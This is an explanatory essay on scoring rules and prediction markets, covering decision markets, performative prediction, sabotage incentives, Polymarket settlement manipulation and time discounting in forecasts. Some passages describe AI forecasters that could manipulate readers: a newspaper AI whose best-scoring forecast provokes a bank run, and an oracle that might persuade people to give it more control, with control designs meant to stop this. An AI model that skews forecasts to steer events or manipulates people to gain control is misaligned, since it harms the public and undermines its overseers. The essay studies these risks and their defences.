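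The coin example therefore supports Dynomight about markets that stay open while news arrives, and Hanson about markets that open and close just before the decision. In the comments under Dynomight's post, Hanson wrote that prices converge on the estimate that wins bets and that decision makers should use that estimate. This advice fails in the harder coin example unless the market also opens and closes just before the decision. The price that wins bets in that example is 74 cents, and an operator who uses it flips the worse coin.

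A reader's objection in the same comments helps explain why timing matters. Overpaying for an option is safe only while a refund is likely. If a trader's own bid could make the operator flip B, and no further news is coming, she would be paying more than 59 cents for a 59% chance. Her bid can be worth making only if someone, possibly another trader, will learn something after it.

Dynomight also proved that no change to the payouts can fix a market whose operator refunds bets when the price ends below some level. Suppose one trader thinks coin B lands heads either always or never, and another thinks it either always lands heads or is fair. Both give the always-heads version a 59% chance, so the first expects B to land heads 59% of the time and the second about 80%. But if the coin's type is announced before the market closes, the operator flips B only when it always lands heads, so both traders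 expect the same payment from any contract. As in the theorem of Chen and colleagues, no payout can reward a belief about what would have happened in cases that never occur.

### Decision makers who know more than the market

Careful timing doesn't help if the decision maker knows something that the traders don't. Suppose a company will be worth 100 if the board replaces the chief executive. If the board keeps him, the company will be worth either 120 or 70, and only the board knows which. Traders think these two values are equally likely, so they would expect an average of 95 if the board kept him regardless of what it knows, which is worse than replacing him. But they also know that the board will keep him only if the company would be worth 120. The price conditional on keeping him is therefore 120, which seems to show that he should stay.

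In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson gives a similar example, which he says he chose to make the bias as large as possible. When he varied how the two values depend on each other, prices rarely favored the wrong choice. His remedy is to let people with inside information trade. A board member who knows that the company would be worth 70 would sell until the price fell to about 70. He also suggests paying more for information just before the prices count, so that it comes out in time. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, applies similar conditions to forecasts for people who award grants. A specific person must be making the decision soon and must supply the background to it, and the decision must be hard for that person to reverse.

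The other remedy is to occasionally decide at random, which restores full support. In one of Hanson's versions, the decision maker rolls two dice and, if both show one, tosses a coin to decide. A separate set of contracts counts only in those cases. The toss doesn't depend on what the board knows, so the prices of these contracts show the effect of the decision. In the example, they would be 95 for keeping the chief executive and 100 for replacing him. Only one decision in 72 goes the wrong way as a result. But a trade on either option counts only if both dice show one and the coin picks that option, so the operator cancels 71 in every 72 of these trades, and traders tie up their money for a small chance of profit.

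Hanson prefers to reject at random about 5% of the changes that a futarchy would otherwise adopt, since declining a good change usually does less harm than making a bad one. He expects this to give good estimates of what happens without a change, but that depends on how many proposals are rejected for other reasons. Suppose the system rejects half of 200 proposals on their merits and then 5 of the other 100 at random. Only 5 of the 105 rejections are random, so the price conditional on rejection still mostly describes proposals that somebody had reason to turn down. Even if the system would otherwise accept 95% of proposals, about half the rejections would be on the merits. One reader of Hanson's post asked whether the market would have to count only the random decisions, and with these numbers it would.

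## What if the forecaster can influence the event?

When people use a forecast to choose between options, it determines which option's result they see. Some forecasts also change the chance of the event they describe, as when a published warning that a bank may fail leads depositors to withdraw their money. Machine-learning researchers call this performative prediction.

Suppose that once a forecaster has reported r, the chance of the event is 0.2 + 0.6r. The only report that matches the resulting chance is 0.5, which is called the fixed point, and its expected Brier loss is 0.25. If she reports 0, the chance falls to 0.2 and her expected loss is only 0.20. If she reports 1, the chance rises to 0.8 and her expected loss is again 0.20. In general, her expected loss is 0.2 + 0.2r(1 − r), which is highest at the honest report, r = 0.5.

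In the expected Brier loss, p(1 − p) + (r − p)², the event's chance p now depends on her report r, so she can influence the first term as well. A report of 0 adds 0.04 to her loss because it is wrong by 0.2, but it also makes the event easier to predict, which reduces her loss by 0.09.

### How far the best report strays from the truth

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, count a report as honest if it matches what the forecaster believes once she has made it. They proved that no strictly proper rule guarantees honesty. For any such rule and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is some form of influence under which that probability is the only honest report but another report scores better. Under fairly mild conditions, if the form of influence is drawn at random, the best report is almost never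 honest.

Under the Brier score, raising the report slightly from a fixed point r changes the expected loss at a rate of (1 − 2r) times the slope of the influence, which is how fast the event's probability changes with the report. That rate is zero only if r is 0.5 or the slope is zero at r.

Weak influence does less damage. Suppose the chance is 0.24 + 0.2r, so that the honest report is 0.3. The best report is about 0.23, which makes the chance 0.29 and raises her expected score by only 0.003 compared with reporting 0.3. For the Brier score, Oesterheld and colleagues proved that the best report misses the resulting chance by at most the slope times the report's distance from 0.5. With a slope of 0.2, the error can't exceed ten percentage points. They also simulated forecasts over five outcomes with 948 random forms of influence. The best report was on average 0.10 away from the probabilities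 it produced and 0.15 away from the fixed point, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences. Chan's earlier paper, *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022), showed for particular forms of influence that proper rules can reward experts for manipulating the world, and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids this.

Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI program forecasts a bank run. The formula they chose for readers' reactions allows three honest forecasts, 10%, 60% and 90%, each of which matches the chance of a run once it is published. With the Brier score, the program's expected loss is 0.09 if it forecasts 10% or 90%. But its expected loss is lowest, at 0.054, if it announces that a run is certain, because the announcement makes the chance of a run 94.6%. A program that only optimized its score would therefore make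 that announcement and probably cause a run.

Choosing a different proper rule can reduce the error. Every proper rule comes from a convex curve G, and unless the best report is 0 or 1, its error r − p equals the slope of the influence times G′(r)/G″(r). If G(r) = e^(60r), that ratio is always 1/60, so in the opening example the best report is 0.525 and the chance is 0.515. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, for yes-or-no questions, a designer who knows a limit on the slope can make the error as small as she likes in this way.

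The drawback is that the stakes vary enormously with the forecast. The expected loss from a small misreport is proportional to G″, which for this curve is about 22,000 times higher at a probability of two thirds than at one half. They proved that the stakes vary exponentially under every rule with comparable accuracy. When several forecasts are honest, such a rule also favours the highest one, or the lowest if the designer mirrors the curve, so she would have to pick the version that doesn't reward a bank run. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

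The problem goes away if the forecaster stops trying to make the event easier to predict. Suppose she starts by reporting 0, sees that the chance is then 0.2, reports 0.2, sees that it becomes 0.32, and so on. Each time she picks the best report for the chance that her last report produced, and her reports approach 0.5. Someone who repeatedly retrains a program on the results of its own forecasts does something similar. In the bank example, this process leads from a first forecast of 50% to 10%, and from 70% to 90%. The program isn't optimizing for either result, but its first forecast determines whether the bank ends up in trouble. Oesterheld and colleagues also found that prediction markets end up close to a fixed point if each trader is small, because no single trader then has much influence.

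### Forecasts that defeat themselves

Sometimes no forecast can match the chance that results from announcing it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes officials who impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases is above one half. In the paper's simplified version, distancing always works and cases always surge without it. A forecast above one half is then wrong because the officials act on it, and any other forecast is wrong because they don't. This can happen only because the officials' response jumps at one half. If the chance changes smoothly with the forecast, there is always at least one fixed point, meaning a forecast that equals the chance it produces.

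Boeken and colleagues propose asking for a forecast for each possible response. For example, "a surge without distancing, no surge with it" is correct whatever the officials do. This works if the forecast affects the event only through the response and nothing else influences both the response and the event.

It also brings back the steering problem of decision markets. Boeken and colleagues proved that, when a forecast may influence the response in any way, essentially no ordinary scoring rule makes an honest forecast the best one. Their proof constructs a case where people choose a response whose outcome is hard to predict if the forecast is honest, and a response whose outcome is easy to predict if the forecaster tells one particular lie. The forecaster then expects a better score by lying, even about the response people actually choose. The finding holds even when people choose at random,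 unless the scorer uses inverse-probability weighting.

A decision maker who picks the option with the best forecast and can put a value on results can pay the forecaster that value plus a small proper score. Suppose a company knows that its two products' chances of success differ by more than 0.3. It pays the expert 1 if the launched product succeeds, plus 0.3 × (1 − (r − x)²), where r is her forecast for that product and x is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. If she believes that A has a 0.5 chance and B has a 0.1 chance, she expects 0.725 from getting A launched and 0.373 from getting B launched. The score is never worth more than 0.3, so it can't make up for what she would lose by getting the worse product launched, but it does reward her for stating A's chance exactly. Oesterheld and Conitzer's limit on how much detail a company can reward doesn't apply here, because the company knows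 something about the size of the gap.

The other way is to charge only for inaccuracy, which means estimating the term p(1 − p) and taking it out of the score. With two independent outcomes that follow the same forecast, the penalty can be simply

(x₁ − r) × (x₂ − r).

On average this equals (p − r)². In the opening example, a report of 0 now has an average penalty of 0.04, and the honest 0.5 has none. Boeken and colleagues give versions for larger samples and for outcomes measured on a scale. All versions need at least two outcomes for each response that people choose, which is feasible for traffic on comparable mornings but not for one bank. The method also gives every true forecast the same average penalty. In the bank example, 10% and 90% both have an average penalty of zero, though readers would much prefer one of them.

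### Answers that nobody reads

Another approach is to score only the forecasts that had no chance to influence anything. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed this for an oracle, an AI system that can only answer questions. They worried that a very capable oracle could use its answers to manipulate readers, perhaps into giving it more control, and they deliberately assumed the worst about its abilities.

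In their design, a random event occasionally hides the oracle's answer from everyone. When this happens, an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule. Otherwise, the operators give the oracle a reward of zero and switch it off before reading its answer.

This is a random spot check in which nobody reads the checked answers. The oracle does best to report the probability of the event when nobody reads the forecast, and nothing it says can change that probability. It can't gain by causing a panic with a false answer, because people read the answer only when the reward is already fixed at zero. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) shows the same thing with a causal diagram, in which no path leads from the world where people read the answer to the oracle's reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this kind of forecaster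 a counterfactual oracle because it forecasts what would happen if nobody saw its forecast.

That is also the main objection to it. Suppose the chance in the opening example is 0.3 if nobody reads a forecast. The oracle forecasts 0.3, people read it, and the chance becomes 0.38. Armstrong and O'Rourke found the same effect when they trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. A company whose forecast stayed hidden earned a fixed amount. If investors saw the forecast, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error on hidden forecasts went to zero, but its error on published ones didn't. A company that would have earned 6 got a forecast of 6 and then earned 7.8. A published forecast of 10.5 would have come true.

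Whether this matters depends on what the reader wants to know. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions. A town that hears "without action, a 40% chance of a flood" can build a wall, and should be pleased if the forecast turns out too high. But an investor who buys shares after reading a profit forecast wants to know what the company will earn given that others have read the forecast too, and the oracle doesn't tell him that.

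Rare scoring causes other difficulties. If the operators hide one answer in a hundred, the oracle learns from only one answer in a hundred. Hiding more deprives users of answers they wanted. Asking a second oracle doesn't solve this, because the first would then be forecasting a world in which people read the second one's answer. The automatic system also has to be able to score the question without help. Asking whether a treatment will work is useful only if somebody tries the treatment even when the answer is hidden. If the forecaster were a human expert, an interest in what readers do would also outweigh the score more easily, as it does under rare audits. Armstrong and O'Rourke avoid this last problem by assuming that the oracle cares only about its reward.

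*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which answers are missing only in the imagined world the system uses for planning. Users then get every answer, but the quality of the answers depends on how well the system's model describes a world without those answers.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design lets people read every answer but restricts the oracle to a short list of safe ones. This may stop an oracle from persuading people to release it. It helps much less with self-fulfilling forecasts, because a forecast given as a whole percentage is already chosen from a list of 101 answers, and one such answer from the newspaper's program was enough to start a bank run. They advise against asking this kind of oracle questions where naming an unlikely outcome can make it likely.

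### Changing the event after the forecast

A forecaster may also be able to act on the event directly. *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, by Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), notes that a market on whether a terrorist attack will happen may encourage terrorism, and that a company's internal market on whether a product will be released successfully may encourage sabotage.

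Suppose an employee reports a probability r that a product will come out on time, and her reward is 1 − (r − x)², where x is 1 if it does and 0 if it is delayed. An on-time release gives her 2r − 1 more than a delay, so she gains from a delay if she reported less than 0.5. If she believes the chance is 0.5 and could easily hold up the work, she expects 0.75 from reporting honestly and doing nothing, but she can get 1 for certain by reporting 0 and causing a delay.

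Shi and colleagues call a payment scheme principal-aligned if it never encourages forecasters to take actions that harm whoever is paying. One simple example adds a bonus of 1 if the product is released on time. The bonus doesn't change the employee's best report for any given chance of an on-time release. If she reports r, she now earns 2r more when the release is on time than when it is late, so she never gains by delaying it. An honest employee who believes the chance is p expects to earn 1 + p², while one who reports 0 and sabotages the product earns 1.

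The bonus becomes expensive when many people forecast. In a market that pays each trader for improving on the last forecast, the payments add up to at most 1, however many traders there are. But a trader who moves the forecast from a down to b earns 2(a − b) more if there is a delay, and this difference can be as large as 2. Every trader who could cause a delay therefore needs a bonus. With 100 traders, the company may have to promise up to 200 to avoid rewarding sabotage in a market that would otherwise cost it at most 1. Shi and colleagues proved that with n forecasters, the worst-case cost of any principal-aligned mechanism is roughly proportional to n times the cost of one that isn't.

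A milder form of sabotage is working slowly. Bacon, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting Your Own Effort*, consider a worker who knows roughly how long a task will take and a manager who forecasts the completion time. If the company penalises only the squared error of the forecast, the two can agree on a late date and the worker can finish exactly then. They found the rules that prevent this. For a task that can take at most ten days, one such rule pays both of them

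(10 − time taken)² − (forecast − time taken)².

Suppose the task takes either two or six days at full speed, with equal probability. An honest forecast of four days earns 36 on average. Forecasting six days and always finishing on the sixth earns only 16. The worker must share in the reward for accuracy, because otherwise he may hide what he knows to get an easier deadline. The scheme assumes that he can't claim to have finished before he really has, and that, apart from the score, he doesn't prefer to work slowly.

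### Moving the price that settles a bet

These repairs require somebody who wants a particular outcome and is willing to pay for it. A public market has no such person, and some of its contracts are easy to influence. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) studies contracts that pay a dollar if the price of an asset is above some level at a set time. Someone who owns the contract can buy the asset just before that time to push its price above that level.

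In their model, the asset is equally likely to have a high or a low value. One person buys or sells the contract, then one order for the asset arrives, and another arrives just before the close. Some traders know the asset's value and others trade at random. A manipulator, who has no information about the value, sometimes buys the contract. When she does, she also places the asset order just before the close. A dealer in each market quotes prices and breaks even on average where competition allows. The dealers see every order and know how often the manipulator takes part, but they can't see who placed each order.

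If the first order for the asset was a buy, the price has already moved in her favor and she does nothing. If it was a sell, she buys the asset to push the price back up. The more often she does this, the less the asset's dealer raises the price after a late purchase, because late buyers are less likely to be informed. She therefore does best by taking part only occasionally. With the values that Dai and colleagues use to illustrate the model, their formulas imply that about 4% of contract buyers are manipulators. A manipulator pays 50 cents for a contract, collects 69 cents on average, spends 14 cents on pushing the price and makes a profit of about 5 cents.

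The ordinary buyer also pays 50 cents, but her contract is now worth only 47, even though she never trades with the manipulator. After an early sell, a genuine late purchase raises the asset's price less than it should, because the asset's dealer suspects a push. The contract's dealer gains, because he can't lower his price below 50 cents without offering to buy at a higher price than he sells at. In this example, nearly three quarters of the ordinary buyers' losses go to him, a fifth covers the cost of the pushes, and about 7% is the manipulator's profit. The asset's closing price also reveals less about its true value.

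The assumption that dealers know how often the manipulator takes part is a strong one. Dai and colleagues defend it by pointing out that such contracts can settle hundreds of times a day on a public record, so dealers can learn this. If dealers didn't know, manipulators would keep entering until their profit disappeared.

### The five-minute Bitcoin bets

Dai and colleagues also looked for this behaviour on Polymarket, a prediction market that records every trade on a public blockchain. On February 12, 2026, Polymarket launched a contract that paid a dollar if Bitcoin's price was at least as high at the end of a five-minute period as at the start. Chainlink, a data service, supplied the official price by combining prices from many exchanges. The contract used a single reading at the close, so a trader trying to influence the outcome had to move the price only for a moment.

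After the launch, net orders for Bitcoin on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, rose by about 50% in the last ten seconds of each period. The rise was 3.9 times as large in periods when the bet was nearly even, when a small price change was most likely to decide it. In those periods, about a quarter of the late price movement reversed within ten seconds, which suggests that the orders didn't reflect lasting news. The contracts that traded in a typical period were worth about $105,000 at most, while Bitcoin trading on Binance totaled $3.15 million.

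The researchers labeled a period manipulated if its late orders were among the most unusual 10%, which gave about 1,600 periods in two months. When those orders went against a side that had a 90% to 100% chance just before the close, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal periods. This is weaker evidence of manipulation than it looks, because a large enough burst of orders would overturn some bets whatever the motive. The researchers also considered whether dealers were buying Bitcoin to hedge the bets they had sold, but a dealer has little to hedge when a bet is almost decided, and would normally hedge gradually.

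The researchers identified 821 of about 243,000 accounts as likely manipulators. These accounts made $8.2 million in the marked periods and broke even in the others, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million in the marked periods. The researchers picked these accounts because they had made money in the marked periods, so the profits alone don't prove that their owners moved the price. Unlike Polymarket's trades, Binance's can't be traced to individuals on a public record.

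Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract, which settled in the same way, had shown a rise in late orders of only about 7%, with no detectable effect on the price. The best evidence came from a change in the rules. In August 2026, a few weeks after Bloomberg reported on the first version of the paper, Polymarket began to settle on an average price, which from August 14 covered the last 60 seconds. A push in the last ten seconds then moved the official price only a sixth as much as before. The late burst of orders largely disappeared, and the remaining large late orders no longer changed the winner more often than usual. Traders reacting to news about Bitcoin would have had no reason to stop.

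The profits also nearly disappeared. Accounts that the same method identified in the 79 days before the change had made $7.4 million in the marked periods, and they made $8,000 in the 79 days after it. Any group chosen for its past winnings would probably win less later, but luck would hardly explain a fall of that size. The remaining orders also did not bunch up across the 60 seconds when the bet was close, as they would have if the manipulators had spread out their purchases.

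## What do long waits for the outcome do to forecasts?

Many of the questions people most want answered take years to settle, and most people prefer a reward now to the same reward in ten years. Economists describe this preference with a discount rate. At a rate of 10% a year, a payment of 1 in ten years is worth 1/1.1¹⁰ today, or about 0.39.

If the question settles on a fixed date, discounting doesn't distort the report. Suppose an employer asks whether a country's population will be above 50 million in ten years and pays the forecaster after that year's census. Today she values her expected reward at

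0.39 × [p · S(r, 1) + (1 − p) · S(r, 0)].

The discount factor multiplies the score for either outcome, so the honest report is still best under a proper rule. The wait has the same effect on the forecaster as scoring a random 39% of forecasts.

A long wait also weakens a forecaster's incentives. In the earlier example, research raised her expected score by 0.16. If she has to wait ten years for the score, that gain is worth only 0.06 to her now, and she will skip any research that costs her more. Outside interests also have more influence on her report. The forecaster who receives a tenth of the number she reports will say 0.83 instead of 0.75 if she gets that benefit today and the score in ten years. The employer can restore the original incentives by promising 2.6 times as much for the score, or he can score her against something that becomes available sooner than the outcome.

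### When one answer comes sooner than the other

Now suppose the question is whether a volcano will erupt within ten years. An eruption settles it at once, but if the volcano stays quiet, nobody gets a score until the deadline. Write d₁ for the discount factor on a score that follows an eruption and d₀ for the factor on a score at the deadline. These factors play the part of unequal chances of being scored, so the forecaster's best report is

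p · d₁ / (p · d₁ + (1 − p) · d₀).

Suppose she believes there is a 0.3 chance of an eruption, and that it would come in year five. With a discount rate of 10%, d₁ is 0.62 and d₀ is 0.39, so her best report is about 0.41. To get this report, she multiplies her true odds by 1.1 for each year between the eruption and the deadline. The table shows the best report for a belief of 0.3 at other rates and dates.

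| Discount rate | Event would come 1 year before the deadline | 5 years before | 9 years before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 30% | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.82 |

Unlike with audits, it makes no difference here whether the employer pays rewards or charges penalties, because the forecaster's report doesn't affect when the question settles. She also gains very little by exaggerating. With a reward of 1 − (r − x)², reporting her honest 0.30 is worth 0.341 to her today and reporting 0.41 is worth 0.346, so even a mild preference for honesty could outweigh the incentive to exaggerate.

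If the employer asks instead whether the volcano will stay quiet for ten years, only a "no" can arrive early. Her belief is then 0.7 and her best report is 0.59, so she overstates the risk of an eruption under either wording. Other questions can settle early with either answer. For example, the question of whether a certain manager will become the next chief executive settles when the company appoints that manager or somebody else. The forecaster then overstates the probability of whichever answer she expects to arrive sooner, and she reports honestly if she discounts both equally.

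### A test on Metaculus

Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, showed that this problem affects every strictly proper rule for yes-or-no questions whenever discounting gives the two outcomes different weights. They also proved a theorem about forecasts of when something will happen. Suppose a forecaster states the chance that the volcano will have erupted by each date, and the scorer applies the continuous ranked probability score, with dates as the thresholds, as soon as it erupts. Her best report for any date t is

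(her true chance by t) × (average discount factor for eruptions by t) / (average discount factor overall).

The score arrives sooner on average when the volcano erupts before t, so the fraction is never below 1 and her forecast always makes the eruption look earlier than she expects. Suppose she is sure that the volcano will erupt within ten years and thinks every moment equally likely. At a 10% discount rate, her best forecast puts 62% on the first five years, although she believes the probability is 50%. An extremely impatient forecaster would predict an eruption at the first moment when one is possible. The theorem holds for any pattern of discounting in which a later payment is never worth more than an earlier one.

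Hoga and Lehmann tested whether people respond to this incentive. They sorted 2,005 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus by hand. Of these, 775 settled on a scheduled date, such as whether Republicans would control the US Senate after the 2022 election. Another 798 could settle early, but only as a yes, such as whether Ukraine would cut the land bridge between Crimea and Russia before 2024. Hoga and Lehmann then studied 202 forecasters who had made many forecasts on both kinds of question. When these forecasters said 25%, the event happened 23.2% of the time for scheduled questions and 17.1% of the time for questions that could end early.

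The two groups of questions covered different subjects. Elections accounted for 25% of the forecasts on scheduled questions and 3% of those on the other questions. Hoga and Lehmann therefore reweighted the forecasts to match the mix of topics and compared each forecaster's record on the two kinds of question. Neither step changed the result much. The table shows the forecasts that their fitted lines imply.

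| How often the events happened | Typical forecast, scheduled questions | Typical forecast, questions that could end early as a yes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 15% |
| 30% | 33% | 36% |
| 50% | 52% | 58% |
| 70% | 70% | 79% |

The straight lines fail at the top of the range, where they imply a forecast of just over 100% for events that happened 90% of the time. Hoga and Lehmann estimate that forecasts on the early-ending questions would have been at least 3.5% more accurate if their bias had been as small as on the scheduled questions.

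It is less clear that discounting caused the gap. Most forecasts were made less than a year ahead, with a median of 118 days. Even if every event that happened had come a year before its deadline, the discount rate would have to be about 60% a year to raise a forecast from 70% to 79%. People may be that impatient about points on a website, but they may also expect too much change.

Hoga and Lehmann argue against a mental bias of this kind by pointing to 197 questions that could resolve early only as "no". Forecasts on those questions tended to be too low, though the pattern was less clear, and they think it implausible that a bias would reverse with the wording. But a tendency to expect change would reverse in this way, because someone who overestimates the chance that a government will fall also underestimates the chance that it will survive. Also, most of the 197 questions were about sports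 competitions.

They also repeated the analysis using only each person's first forecast on a question, and then only the last. For events that happened half the time, the fitted lines imply a gap of about six percentage points on first forecasts and three on last ones. Discounting would produce a larger gap when the wait is longer, but so would any error that fades as the deadline approaches. Hoga and Lehmann suggest a controlled experiment, which could also measure how strongly forecasters discount.

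At least one forecaster has described this motive. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, quote a leading user of the forecasting website CSET-Foretell on whether the US government would sue Apple, Amazon or Facebook under antitrust law by January 2025. The user expected to earn a lot of points if the answer was yes, but said that a no might take five years to be scored and "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions then".

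### Taking away the advantage of an early yes

The scorer could make rewards grow with time, for example by multiplying each score by 1.1 for every year that passes. A forecaster with a 10% discount rate would then value all dates equally and report honestly, but the scorer has to know her rate. In the volcano example, a forecaster with a 20% rate would report 0.40, which is better than the 0.52 she would report without the scheme. One with a 5% rate would report 0.25, because the scheme makes late answers worth more to her than early ones.

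Hoga and Lehmann prefer to ask whether the event will have happened by a certain date and to pay nobody before then, even if the volcano erupts in year five. The rewards for both outcomes are then discounted equally, so honest reporting is the best strategy. But every forecaster has to wait the full ten years, which weakens the incentive to do research. The method also works only for rewards that the scorer controls, which excludes the credit a commentator gets as soon as a prediction comes true.

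The scorer can shorten the wait by asking for the chance of an eruption by the end of each year and paying for each answer when that year ends. Each answer has a fixed payment date, so honesty is best for all of them, and the forecaster has an incentive from the first year. The total is a weighted continuous ranked probability score, with the discount factors as weights. Like the flood agency's weights on rainfall thresholds, they depend on the threshold (here, the date) and not on the outcome. Hoga and Lehmann object that scoring a forecast continuously is difficult in practice, and that a list of yearly chances contains less information than a full forecast of the date.

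They consider two other options. Paying nothing removes the incentive to misreport, but it also removes the incentive to be accurate, and forecasters would still gain reputation from an early success. Correcting the published forecasts afterwards requires knowing how much people exaggerate. The Metaculus results can't be used to estimate this for other settings, because the exaggeration depends on how long the wait is and how impatient the forecasters are.

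### A score with the same flaw built in

A scoring formula can cause this distortion even in a forecaster with unlimited patience. In 2021, Good Judgment Open, CSET-Foretell and other websites that ran on software from the company Cultivate Labs used such a formula, which Sempere and Lawsen call the participation-rate weighted Brier score. It averaged a forecaster's Brier loss over the days on which she had a forecast in place, then multiplied that average by the share of the question's life that those days covered. Subtracting the crowd's loss first did not change her best report.

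The flaw is that a question's life ended when it settled. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks, and if it doesn't, the question settles as a no after a year. The forecaster reports r for the first two weeks. If the event happens, those two weeks are the whole life of the question and she loses (1 − r)². If it doesn't, she changes her forecast to zero, and the two weeks count for only 2/52 of the total. Her expected loss is

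0.1 × (1 − r)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × r²,

which is lowest when r is 0.74. She expects to lose 0.026 by reporting 74%, compared with 0.081 if she honestly reports 10%. The shorter the first period, the worse the distortion. Someone who sees a 1% chance that an event happens on the first day of a two-year question, and no chance after that, should report 88%. Sempere and Lawsen put this figure at 99.86%, which doesn't follow from their formula.

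Sempere and Lawsen also showed that the score can reward forecasters for pushing their probabilities towards 0 or 100%. If an event has a 60% chance of happening in the first half of a question's life and no chance in the second, the best report at the start is 75%. The Good Judgment Project, a research team that won a US government forecasting tournament, had pushed its averaged forecasts towards the extremes. Sempere and Lawsen estimated that exploiting the flaw could have improved its scores by 10% to 20%. The project reported that its best forecasters were 35% to 72% more accurate than any rival team, so it would probably have won without that gain.

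They point to a question on Good Judgment Open as evidence that the flaw affected real forecasts. It asked whether Thailand's prime minister, Prayut Chan-o-cha, would leave office before 23 April 2021. They thought the crowd's early forecasts were far too high, as the flawed score would encourage, though they doubt that anyone exaggerated on purpose. This is weak evidence because it is only one question, and the news at the time may have made his departure look likely.

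The scorer can fix the formula by dividing by the question's planned length and counting zero loss for the days after an early answer. In the example, the first two weeks then have a weight of 2/52 whatever the answer is, and 10% is again the best report. Metaculus already treats early answers this way. This corrects the arithmetic but doesn't reduce a forecaster's impatience.

### Money locked in a market

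Waiting affects traders in prediction markets more directly, because they pay for a contract now and collect only when the market settles. Suppose a contract costs 50 cents and a trader thinks it has a 60% chance of paying a dollar. Her expected return is 20% whether the market settles tomorrow or in five years, but over five years a risk-free bond paying 4% a year would earn her nearly 22%.

Long waits pull prediction-market prices towards 50 cents. Suppose everybody agrees that an event has a 95% chance, the market settles in two years, and traders could earn 4% a year elsewhere. A contract on yes is then worth buying only below 88 cents, which is 95 cents divided by 1.04². A contract on no is worth buying only below 4.6 cents, which requires a yes price above 95.4 cents. Nobody gains by trading at prices in between, so the price can stay as much as seven cents too low but less than half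 a cent too high. For an event with a 5% chance, the range runs from 4.6 to 12 cents, so the price can be much too high but hardly too low.

The likelier side of a bet ties up more money. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) describes a 2012 model by the economist Antweiler that shows the same asymmetry among traders who disagree. If a contract worth 20 cents sells for 18, buyers expect to earn 11%. If it sells for 22, people who bet against it pay 78 cents for something worth 80 and expect to earn less than 3%. Traders therefore have less reason to correct an overpriced long shot than an underpriced one.

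When yes can resolve early, prices are also distorted, as in the volcano question. Suppose traders discount at 10% a year and agree that the volcano has a 0.3 chance of erupting, in year five if at all. They would pay at most 19 cents for yes and 27 cents for no, so nobody trades while yes costs between 19 and 73 cents. Yes and no are equally good value when yes costs 41 cents, which matches the impatient forecaster's best report.

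### How far off are long-dated prices?

In 2013, Page and Clemen studied more than 500,000 trades in 1,787 markets on Intrade, an earlier prediction market. According to Maresca, they found that prices were fairly accurate close to settlement, but when settlement was far off, likely events were priced too low and unlikely ones too high. In markets with more than 100 days to run, prices of 20 and 80 cents were off by between 4.7 and 10.9 percentage points.

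*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) found the same pattern in 292 million trades on Polymarket and the US-regulated prediction market Kalshi. Le summarised the errors with a slope. Leaving aside any general lean towards yes or no, the true odds equal the odds implied by the price, raised to the power of the slope. A slope of 1 means prices are accurate, and a higher slope means they are too close to 50 cents. On Kalshi, the average slope was 0.99 in the last hour before settlement and 1.32 more than a month before it. At a slope of 1.32, a price of 70 cents means a chance of about 75%.

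The average hides large differences between subjects, as Le's slopes for Kalshi show.

| Subject | 12 to 24 hours before settlement | One week to one month | More than a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.05 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Cryptocurrency | 1.01 | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.98 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.89 | 1.11 | 0.96 |

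The interest traders lose while their money is locked up can't explain the errors in political markets a day before settlement, when it is about a hundredth of a cent on a 70-cent contract. Le suggests that these errors occur because confident partisans on both sides cancel each other out and keep the price near the middle. Lost interest can explain more of the error when the wait is long. A trader who wants a return of 7% a year would pay up to 74 cents for a 75% chance that settles in three months, and up to 70 cents if it settles in a year.

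In *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, Gebele and Matthes (2026) tried to measure the cost of tying up money until a contract pays, separately from doubts about the outcome. On Polymarket, a contract that paid a dollar if Jesus Christ did not return in 2025 sold for about 96 cents for months. A buyer at that price would earn about 4.2% by the end of the year, roughly what a savings account might pay, so the price didn't necessarily mean that traders saw a 4% chance of his return.

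One study treated a market price as the probability multiplied by a discount for the wait. To estimate the discount, it used markets in which one side stayed at 90 cents or more for at least a week and never reversed sharply, and took the highest prices at each length of time before settlement as the price of a nearly certain outcome. The average discount was 3.1%, 4.4% or 6.9% a year, depending on how strictly "highest" was defined. Correcting prices for these discounts removed 48%, 60% or 88%, respectively, of the tendency for favourites to look more underpriced the longer the wait.

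Two features of this method probably inflate the results. It counts any remaining doubt about the outcome as part of the discount, as Gebele and Matthes acknowledge. They also selected cases by outcome, leaving out markets that later reversed. Without the favourites that collapsed, favourites will look underpriced even if traders priced them correctly. The formula can't hold for both sides of a market at once, because a yes and a no together cost about a dollar. It works best for near certainties, where almost all the money is on one side. The correction reduced the average Brier loss by less than 1% at every horizon.

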